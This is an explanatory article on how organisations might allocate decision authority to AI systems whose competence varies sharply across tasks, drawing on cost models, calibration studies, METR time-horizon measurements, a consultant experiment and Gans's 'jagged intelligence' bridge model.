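# Allocating decision authority to AI systems whose competence is uneven across tasks

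## What it means to let an AI system decide

Decision authority is the right to act on a choice without someone else's prior approval. A loan officer who may approve loans up to a set sum has decision authority over small loans but not large ones. Organisations now have to set similar limits for AI systems that read medical scans, change computer code, drive cars and handle correspondence. For each kind of choice, they must decide whether the system may go ahead or must wait for a person to approve it.

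AI competence is uneven, or "jagged", in that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs sharply from the human one. A person who can do a hard task can usually do a similar but easier one, whereas current AI models can still outdo experts at one task and fail at another that looks much the same. Skill at one task is therefore weak evidence for granting a system authority over a similar one. How far a system's authority should depend on someone having checked its competence at each task remains an open question.

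### Advice, approval and acting alone

Someone who gets an e-mail asking for a meeting tomorrow at three has to open a calendar, find the day, type in the time and subject, and save the entry. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program from the late 1990s that took over parts of this chore. LookOut scanned each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something.

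In its most limited setting, LookOut gave advice. It displayed a red check mark on an icon, the user could hover over the icon to see a summary of the proposed action, and LookOut did nothing more unless the user clicked. In an automated setting, when its confidence was middling, it asked whether the user wanted an appointment and created one if the user said yes. When its confidence was high, it opened the calendar and filled in a tentative appointment without asking.

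LookOut had authority to open windows and fill in fields, but the user still checked the calendar entry and saved it. A newer assistant that also sent the acceptance to the other party would have far more authority, even if it were no better at reading e-mail. The difference is reversibility, which is how fully and easily someone can undo the effects of a decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses almost the same example, arguing that sending an e-mail calls for stricter limits than drafting one because sending is irreversible.

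A designer can set an AI system's authority separately from its skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate this with an agent whose model, tools and assignment (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same while only the user's role changes. An operator does the planning and gets suggested search queries from the agent. A collaborator splits the work with the agent, and a consultant gives it directions. An approver supplies passwords and confirms consequential steps. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Engineers in aviation and process control had long used a finer scale of ten levels.

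Feng and colleagues also warn that an approver who stops paying attention ends up rubber-stamping. The system then acts alone in practice, even though it formally needs approval.

### Checking competence, and passing cases on

An AI system can be given authority over only some of its tasks. The useful unit is the task class, a set of cases in which the system has the same authority, such as one drug group or one type of file change. For the calendar assistant, short meetings with close colleagues might form one class and meetings with customers another.

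Competence is verified when a test or a reviewed record has shown it on the same class of tasks for which someone seeks authority. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure for doing this. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, they looked for the rule for sending answers to a clinician that required the least human review while reaching a set level of reliability. They then froze the rule and tested it on cases they had held back. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach the same 76% target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. How much a system may safely decide therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can pick out its wrong answers.

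Deferral means passing a single case to another decision-maker, usually a person, instead of deciding it. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's rejection rule, which predates today's models and has a classifier abstain when it is too uncertain. Deferral lets a system keep authority over a class of cases while handing off the occasional difficult one.

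Letting a system act when it is confident enough works only if its confidence is informative. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it could probably settle. For the 87 that survived an audit, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved 9, or 10.3%. Its confidence still had some value as a ranking, since it had given a solved problem a higher score than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A rule such as "act when 80% sure" would be reckless with a system like that. A cut-off that people set using measured results might work, because it needs only the ranking.

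A model's calibration needs to be checked separately from its accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### The expected-cost rule

The basic rule for granting authority compares two costs. Let the system decide a task class when its expected error cost plus the cost of monitoring it is below the expected cost of a person deciding. In symbols, the system should decide when

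$$e_a L + m < e_p L + w$$

where $e_a$ and $e_p$ are the error rates of the AI and the person on that class, $L$ is the cost of an error, $m$ is the cost of monitoring one case and $w$ is the cost of the person's time on it. Reversibility enters through $L$, because an error that someone can quickly undo costs little. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave an early version for failure detection. Their criterion weighs the misses and false alarms of human and machine by what each costs and by how often failures occur.

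Horvitz applied the same reasoning to single cases, which gives probability thresholds for when software should do nothing, ask or act. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the loss is 1 unit for failing to help a user who wants an appointment, 3 for creating an unwanted one, and 0.2 for asking. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the average loss is $p$ for doing nothing and $3(1-p)$ for acting. Asking is better than doing nothing once $p$ passes 20%, and acting is better than asking once $p$ passes about 93%. If the loss for an unwanted appointment rises to 10, the threshold for acting without asking rises to 98%.

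The cost of monitoring is the easiest to forget. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in high-stakes work it can be so high that delegating to a human is cheaper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much to monitor. Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing one action and $h$ the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. If errors do not spread, the best plan is to review everything when $h$ exceeds $c$ and nothing otherwise. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions with strength $\beta$, the best share to leave unreviewed is $(c-h)/(2\beta h)$, provided that lies between 0 and 1. In a worked example where $h$ is a third of $c$, the best plan is still to review about a fifth of actions.

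Whether delegation is worthwhile also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In their illustrative setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who would spend 3 units of effort on the task saves that effort by handing it over unchecked and loses 1.4 units in expected results. The employer gains more from success, so it loses 2.6 units, and it values the saved effort at only 0.9. The worker therefore rationally delegates, which leaves the employer worse off. Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny change in the worker's checking ability can abruptly switch the worker's best choice from one way of working to another.

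### Why the average misleads

Suppose 80% of cases fall into class A and 20% into class B. The AI errs in 1% of A cases and 20% of B cases, while a person errs in 5% of both. The errors per thousand cases are as follows.

| Who decides | Errors in A (800 cases) | Errors in B (200 cases) | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person decides everything | 40 | 10 | 50 (5.0%) |
| AI decides everything | 8 | 40 | 48 (4.8%) |
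| AI decides A, person decides B | 8 | 10 | 18 (1.8%) |

Someone who compares only the average error rates, 4.8% against 5%, would give the AI every decision. That reduces errors slightly, whereas the best available grant of authority reduces them by almost two thirds.

The average can also mislead in the other direction. If monitoring counts as much as three errors per thousand cases, and people's time is given no weight, the overall comparison becomes 51 for the AI against 50 for people. The AI then gets no authority, even though it is five times as reliable as a person on most of the work.

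The AI may still be the better choice where it makes more errors than a person, if those errors are quick to correct. In class B the AI makes 15 more errors per hundred cases than the person does. If correcting an error takes ten minutes, the extra errors add a minute and a half per case. Having a person spend five minutes deciding each case therefore takes more time overall, unless monitoring the AI takes up the difference. If an error in B injures someone, the harm may outweigh the time saved.

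The pattern is milder in real data. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied software that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Doctors erred on about 5.5% of images and the software on 4%, while dividing the images between them reduced errors to roughly 3.5%. Part of that gain came from giving more human attention to each image left to the doctors. Raghu and colleagues also found subsets of 35% to 44% of the images on which the software made no errors, so even a hospital that considered a software error many times worse than a doctor's would have had reason to automate those.

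### What the rule assumes

The two-class example works because it assumes that people know the classes, that they have measured the error rates, that the cases will not change, and that only competence matters. Examples from aviation, office software, medicine, driving, programming and law test each of these assumptions.

The example labels every case with its class, but real cases come unlabelled and can be missorted. Each B case mistaken for an A adds 0.15 expected errors, so missorting half of class B raises the total from 18 to 33. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats not knowing which cases are which as the central problem. He compares an AI system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are unsafe. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span weighted by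 distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but leaves that 80% unchanged. A walker who can see the pylons can use only the short spans. Gans argues on this basis for delegating only where local error is low enough for the stakes, though learning where that is can be slow.

Error rates are harder to measure than they seem. A test of a hundred cases from class A would contain one AI error on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none. Records from daily use can make a system look better than it is because they include reviewers' corrections, a problem Azevedo (2026) calls masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, a system is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the delivered work is right. If an organisation removed the reviewer because of the 90% figure, accuracy would fall back to 67%. Azevedo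 therefore wants authority to depend only on the system's record before correction.

The mix of cases can also change. If class B grows from 20% of cases to just over 21%, the AI's overall error rate passes the person's 5%, and the argument for giving it every case no longer holds. The argument for giving it only class A is unaffected by that change, but would fail if class A itself got harder. Azevedo's model gives records less weight as they age, so a system needs new evidence of competence to keep its authority. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy and lapse when its tools or surroundings change.

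Allocating authority also affects the people who keep or lose it. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who needs a human agent to make an effort to learn which options are good. Such an employer is more likely to leave the decision with the person, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. Tomašev and colleagues list preserving human skill among the aims a delegator might weigh. If the AI decides every class A case, people stop practising on 80% of the cases, and their 5% error rate may soon rise.

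## How uneven current AI models are

An organisation that grants an AI system authority one task class at a time needs to know how much the system's competence varies between classes. If it varied little, a good result on one class would be decent evidence about the rest. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to quantify the variation.

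### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues score a model against people. For each task $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. They then cut off anything beyond a limit $C$, for example 3, so that one task at which the model vastly outdoes people does not swamp the others:

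$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

These scores together make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index $J$ is their standard deviation across the $N$ tasks, where $\bar z$ is their mean:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people at every task, so a uniformly poor model and a uniformly excellent one both get 0.

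The worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | -1.02 |
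| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two $z$ scores. That is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82), so on these figures the newer model is much more even across the two tasks.

Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and it would be a mistake to rely on them. Gemini 3 Pro answered almost all the AIME questions correctly, so its mathematics score could barely rise, while its visual score still had room to improve. A model that got everything right on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however badly it did on other tasks. Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may therefore come from the ceiling of the mathematics test.

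The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The AIME average comes from students who sit the competition, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would become 2.01 and 1.26. The limit also means that a model's score stays the same if it improves from 3 standard deviations above the human average to 30.

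The profile is more useful than the index to someone granting authority, because a single number doesn't show which tasks the system is weak at. They would also want the profile to cover the whole system, including its tools. Morris and colleagues' basic method compares a model without tools to unaided people, but a model with a calculator or a search engine may have quite different weak spots.

### Which tasks to put on the list

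Any profile depends on its list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list. The first covers cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists' standard schemes have only ten to twenty of these, few enough to fit on a summary sheet, but researchers have yet to show that a model's scores on them predict how well it does real work. The second covers practical skills such as coding or writing. These are easier to relate to a job, but there are many of them (a European catalogue has about 14,000), and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. The third covers the tasks for which people and firms use AI. It suits policymakers, but it is always out of date, and the economic value of a task changes over time.

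The practical list is the natural choice for decisions about authority because its entries look most like task classes. But even 14,000 skills may be too coarse for granting authority over one drug group and not another.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a range of AI systems. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest, while planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level but had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, so switching to a better model may improve every ability but leave the same ones relatively weak. The strong abilities are the ones a user notices in conversation, whereas a system that acts alone relies heavily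 on planning, one of the weak ones.

### Strong and weak areas in 2026

Current AI models are strongest in mathematics and programming. In mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 14.25 out of 15 suggests that school contests are no longer much of a test, and models now settle some open problems, including the nine geometry conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' experiment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week.

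Most people find telling the time far easier than any of that. Yet TinyFish (2026), summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that one model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, against about 90% for people. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks across several operating systems, the best model's score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, against 72% for people. Those figures date from early 2026. If OSWorld scores kept rising at that pace, models would have caught up with people within two months.

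Agents that carry out multi-step requests are also uneven across skills. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents in several languages and breaks the results down by skill. Search was the strongest skill, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 83.2% and GPT-5.4 scoring 83.1% outside English. Ambiguity was the hardest for every agent, which is a reason not to count on a system to stop and ask when a request is unclear. These scores count a task as done if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that scores 83% this way might succeed in anywhere from 45% to 83% of single attempts, and an agent acting alone on a live account usually gets only one attempt.

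OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well coding agents do on assignments from the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, yet a manager who had seen only the monitoring would greatly overestimate how often the agents succeed at writing that code.

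Models do even worse at some work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added to its tests in November 2026. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

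### How long a task a model can finish

Success rates on different tests are hard to compare, so METR also uses task length as a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This time is a measure of task difficulty, and the model itself often works several times faster than a person.

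METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing experts on each task and fitting a curve in which every doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by the same factor. For software tasks, that factor averages about 1.8, based on the slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that rate, a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 8-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 99% figure extends the curve well beyond what METR can measure, but it gives an idea of how much more reliable a model would need to be to work safely alone for a week than to be capable of a week's work.

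The horizon varies widely between domains. In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, contest mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, or roughly one to three minutes when the programming horizon was 100 minutes. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. The measure hardly worked for questions about videos, because a video's length had little to do with how hard the questions were. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

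Competence is uneven even among tasks of the same length in the same field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system that scores 50% could therefore deserve full authority over some of those tasks and none over others.

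Time horizons are also rough measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is thus more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. A rule that let a model act alone on anything shorter than two hours would depend on a number that could easily be off by half.

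### Why training leaves peaks and dips

The leading explanation is that training works best where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This method suits mathematics, where an answer can be compared with a known solution, and programming, where code either passes its tests or fails them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on the institute's interviews, points out that the method suits strategic decisions poorly. The results of such decisions may take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. Matters of taste are also hard to mark.

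If this explanation is right, models will tend to be weakest where their competence is hardest to verify and where monitoring them costs the most. This is because a developer who has no automatic check to train with usually has none to test with either.

The choice of training data also affects which tasks a model does well. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's views, he attributes this largely to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data, though it had looked like a benefit of greater size. A buyer who doesn't know what a model was trained on is unlikely to predict such a strength.

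*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) makes a more general argument. It treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to the model, so effort that goes to one ability is lost to others unless they share enough structure to improve together. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay with the same title as the Karpathy notes, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks models generalise far worse than people do and that this is a fundamental problem. Automatic checking would then explain which tasks models do well, with poor generalisation explaining why their strengths stay so narrow.

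*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a network learned to predict the next in a series of boards. Predicting well required computing a sum from the current board and combining it with information carried over from earlier ones. Learning to predict gave the network only an uneven ability to compute the sum, which explained some, but not all, of its wrong predictions. If large models learn in the same way, one could do well at a task despite being unreliable at a step within it, and then fail at a similar task that depends more heavily on that step. The evidence so far comes from one small artificial task.

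Some dips in performance have mundane causes. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, as METR notes in its comparison of domains. Better tools can fix such a problem quickly without necessarily improving the model's judgement.

### Are the gaps closing?

There is good evidence that particular gaps close, sometimes fast. The OSWorld score rose by 54 points in about a year. According to OpenAI's internal figures, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour assignments, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which assignments they give agents, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

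But improvement in weak areas doesn't necessarily make models less uneven. The two groups of OpenAI assignments each gained 22 or 23 points, so the gap between them barely changed. In METR's 2025 comparison, computer use improved about as fast as software did, so its time horizons stayed 40 to 100 times shorter than software's, and self-driving fell further behind. TinyFish also saw no obvious sign in the Stanford data for 2026 that models were becoming less uneven.

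These findings are compatible, because performance on any fixed list of tasks looks more even as models approach perfect scores. Testers then add harder tasks, and new gaps appear. This is roughly what happened in METR's November update, where the software trend continued but models were weak on the newly added judgement tasks. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they say a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

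An organisation has reason to retest the task classes it has refused to automate, since a refusal based on year-old results may well be out of date. It has much less reason to assume that a new model's strengths extend to untested work.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard programming test, for this kind of reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that material from it has entered training data.

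Automatic scoring may also be too generous. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of real programming issues. METR then reviewed the work as a project's maintainers would, including its documentation, test coverage and code quality, and concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what models can do. Claude 3.7 is now an old model, but a test that checks only whether code runs would miss the same kinds of problems in a newer model's work.

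METR's tasks require little outside context, and the people it times know little about the project beforehand. A two-hour task in its collection is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the codebase and the customers. Real jobs also involve interruptions, other people and goals that no program can score. AISI cites an experiment in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine and the model failed to make a profit.

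*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% time horizons implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found on their own internal work. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is shaky because Naam had to convert scores on a general index into task lengths, and some of the internal assignments may have been impossible for anyone. OpenAI also counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without human help, and a researcher may step in on a task the agent would have completed anyway. Even if such problems inflate the ratios tenfold, the benchmark-based horizons would still be three or four times as long as the tasks these companies could leave to an agent.

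## Consultants who could not tell where the AI would fail

An AI's uneven competence would do little harm if users knew which tasks to keep for themselves. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested whether skilled professionals know which tasks those are. The study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026).

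### GPT-4 at Boston Consulting Group

The researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, to use GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or to use GPT-4 after some training in writing prompts.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing a new shoe, from coming up with ideas to writing marketing copy. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and received quality scores more than 40% higher. Those who had done worse than average on a preliminary task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the others.

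The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Graders still rated AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the conclusion was wrong, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have missed the errors.

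GPT-4 had no decision authority here. The consultants could reject anything it wrote and had the evidence to do so. Human approval is therefore weak protection if the person approving can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

The researchers chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the 19-point fall does not measure how much AI harmed consulting work in general. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand problem, though that would not show whether people can anticipate the newer model's failures.

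### Can people learn where a model fails?

One obstacle is that people carry their impression of an AI from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The assistant's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This gave them a poor starting point, though some carry-over is reasonable if an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others.

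Participants then corrected their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the AI, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier cases, and then sees it get five of the next ten right. Their estimate should fall to 65%, but with half the correction it falls only to 72.5%. Because participants mostly relied on the AI according to these estimates, seeing it do well on grammar could lead them to trust it too much on travel.

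*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams made no significant difference.

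Those bids changed surprisingly little. A risk-neutral bidder who trusted the observed error rate would have lowered their bid from 45 cents after one error to 25 after five. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own prompts may explain some of the gap. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a very uneven tool if its failures are easy to predict, such as a calculator, which does arithmetic very well and nothing else.

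Teaching people about a model's failures can help them predict when it will fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, for each of 20 exam questions. The researchers then taught the participants the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures. An earlier study found no benefit from such teaching, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, and people who know the AI is wrong may still not know the right answer.

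The lessons also misled people. Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied warnings to the wrong questions. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so other users might do worse.

As models improve, there may be less to teach users about where they fail. Stringham and colleagues also looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid that type would still face almost 90% of GPT-4o's errors, spread across problems of types it usually got right.

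People also misjudge how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI significantly more than people predicted on 8 of 12 easy tasks, but on only 3 of 12 difficult ones. Almost nobody expected to use it to work out which day is two days after Monday, yet more than 21% did. A policy that leaves each worker to use AI "only where it helps" therefore depends on self-knowledge that many people lack.

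### Gans's bridge

Gans offers a theory of why such hidden weaknesses matter so much. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known point on either side. The right answers wander along the line like a random walk, so the AI has less to go on in the middle of a wide gap. For a task at distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, the expected squared error is

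$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d(X-d)}{X}$$

This is zero at the known points and $X/4$ in the middle, and it averages $X/6$ over the gap.

The known points are the pylons of Gans's bridge, whose alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres average 5 metres, or 6.8 when weighted by distance walked. The difference comes from the inspection paradox: picking a random place on the bridge favours long spans, whereas picking a random span does not. In general,

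$$\text{experienced average} = \text{plain average} \times (1 + CV^2)$$

where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. Here that is 3/5, which gives a factor of 1.36. If pylons are scattered completely at random, the factor is 2.

A test with one question from each gap measures the plain average, while a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line experiences the higher average. Gans sets the value of using the AI on a task at $1 - \sigma^2/q$, where $q$ is the user's tolerance for error, and the value of not using it at 0. With $q = 1$, the estimated value of using the AI everywhere, based on the test, is $1 - 5/6$, or about 0.17 per task, but users actually lose 0.13. A manager who relied on the test would adopt the system, and the staff would be right to complain that it left them worse off.

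The following table applies the same formulas to other ways of placing the pylons.

| Pylons | Spans in each 10 metres | Plain average | Experienced average | Value of using the AI everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original bridge | 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 | -0.13 |
| Twice as many | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.43 |
| Same number, evenly spaced | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.17 |
| One added to the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | -0.10 |
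| One added to the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.40 |

Doubling the number of pylons makes the AI worth using everywhere, but the experienced average is still 1.36 times the plain average. A larger model can improve in this way at every task without its competence becoming more even.

Adding one pylon in the middle of the long span achieves almost as much as adding two to double the number. A test with one question per span would score this no higher than adding a pylon in the short span, because the unweighted average is 3.3 metres either way. Gans concludes that such tests give developers too little reason to fix their models' worst gaps.

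### What a user gains by seeing the gaps

Someone who could see the expected error on each task would use the AI only where that error was below their tolerance. On the original bridge with $q = 1$, they would use it on all of the short span and within 1.17 metres of either end of the long one, which together make up 43% of tasks. This gains an average of 0.24 across all tasks, whereas using the same AI everywhere loses 0.13.

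This shows why it can be better to hand over difficult cases one at a time. If each span is treated as a task class, giving the AI authority over the short span alone yields a benefit of 0.13 per task. Letting it also decide the easy cases in the long span nearly doubles that benefit. But if finding out which cases are easy reduces the benefit by more than 0.24 per task, the user does better without the AI.

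Paying for extra computation can also help. Gans models an AI's slower "reasoning" mode as an additional, imperfect estimate of the answer. If that estimate has an error variance of 1, reasoning cuts the expected squared error from 2 to 0.67 in the middle of the long span, but only from 0.5 to 0.33 in the middle of the short one. A user who can't tell the spans apart has to pay for reasoning on every task or on none.

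Gans shows that when large errors are disproportionately harmful, a user with a lot at stake may do better with a system that is worse on average but has fewer extreme failures.

### Why learning the map is slow

Few users can see where the AI will fail, so they have to learn by checking its results. From each check, they also learn something about similar tasks. Gans considers an ideal user who always tests the task they are least sure about. After an initial period, the variance of this user's belief about the AI's error on that task is at most proportional to $\gamma_t/t$, where $t$ is the number of checks and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ checks could reveal.

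How fast this falls depends on $d$, the number of ways tasks can differ. For one kind of rough landscape, the bound shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/(d+1)}$. Halving it takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, and 64 times as many if they differ in five. This fits the common experience that people can quickly learn to use AI for a standard form but take far longer to learn when to trust it with open-ended work.

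This result guarantees a minimum learning speed for an ideal user, although Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery. The better reason to expect slow learning is that real users fall well short of the ideal. They can't safely test an AI where a failure would hurt someone, and Biswas and colleagues' participants gave too little weight to the evidence they had.

Cautious users who use the AI only for tasks where they already trust it get no evidence about how well it does other tasks, so they may never discover that a new version has improved at them. Gans assumes that updates never make the AI worse at any task, in which case these users only miss the chance to benefit from improvements. If updates can also make it worse, users who rely on their experience with an earlier version may trust it on tasks where they no longer should.

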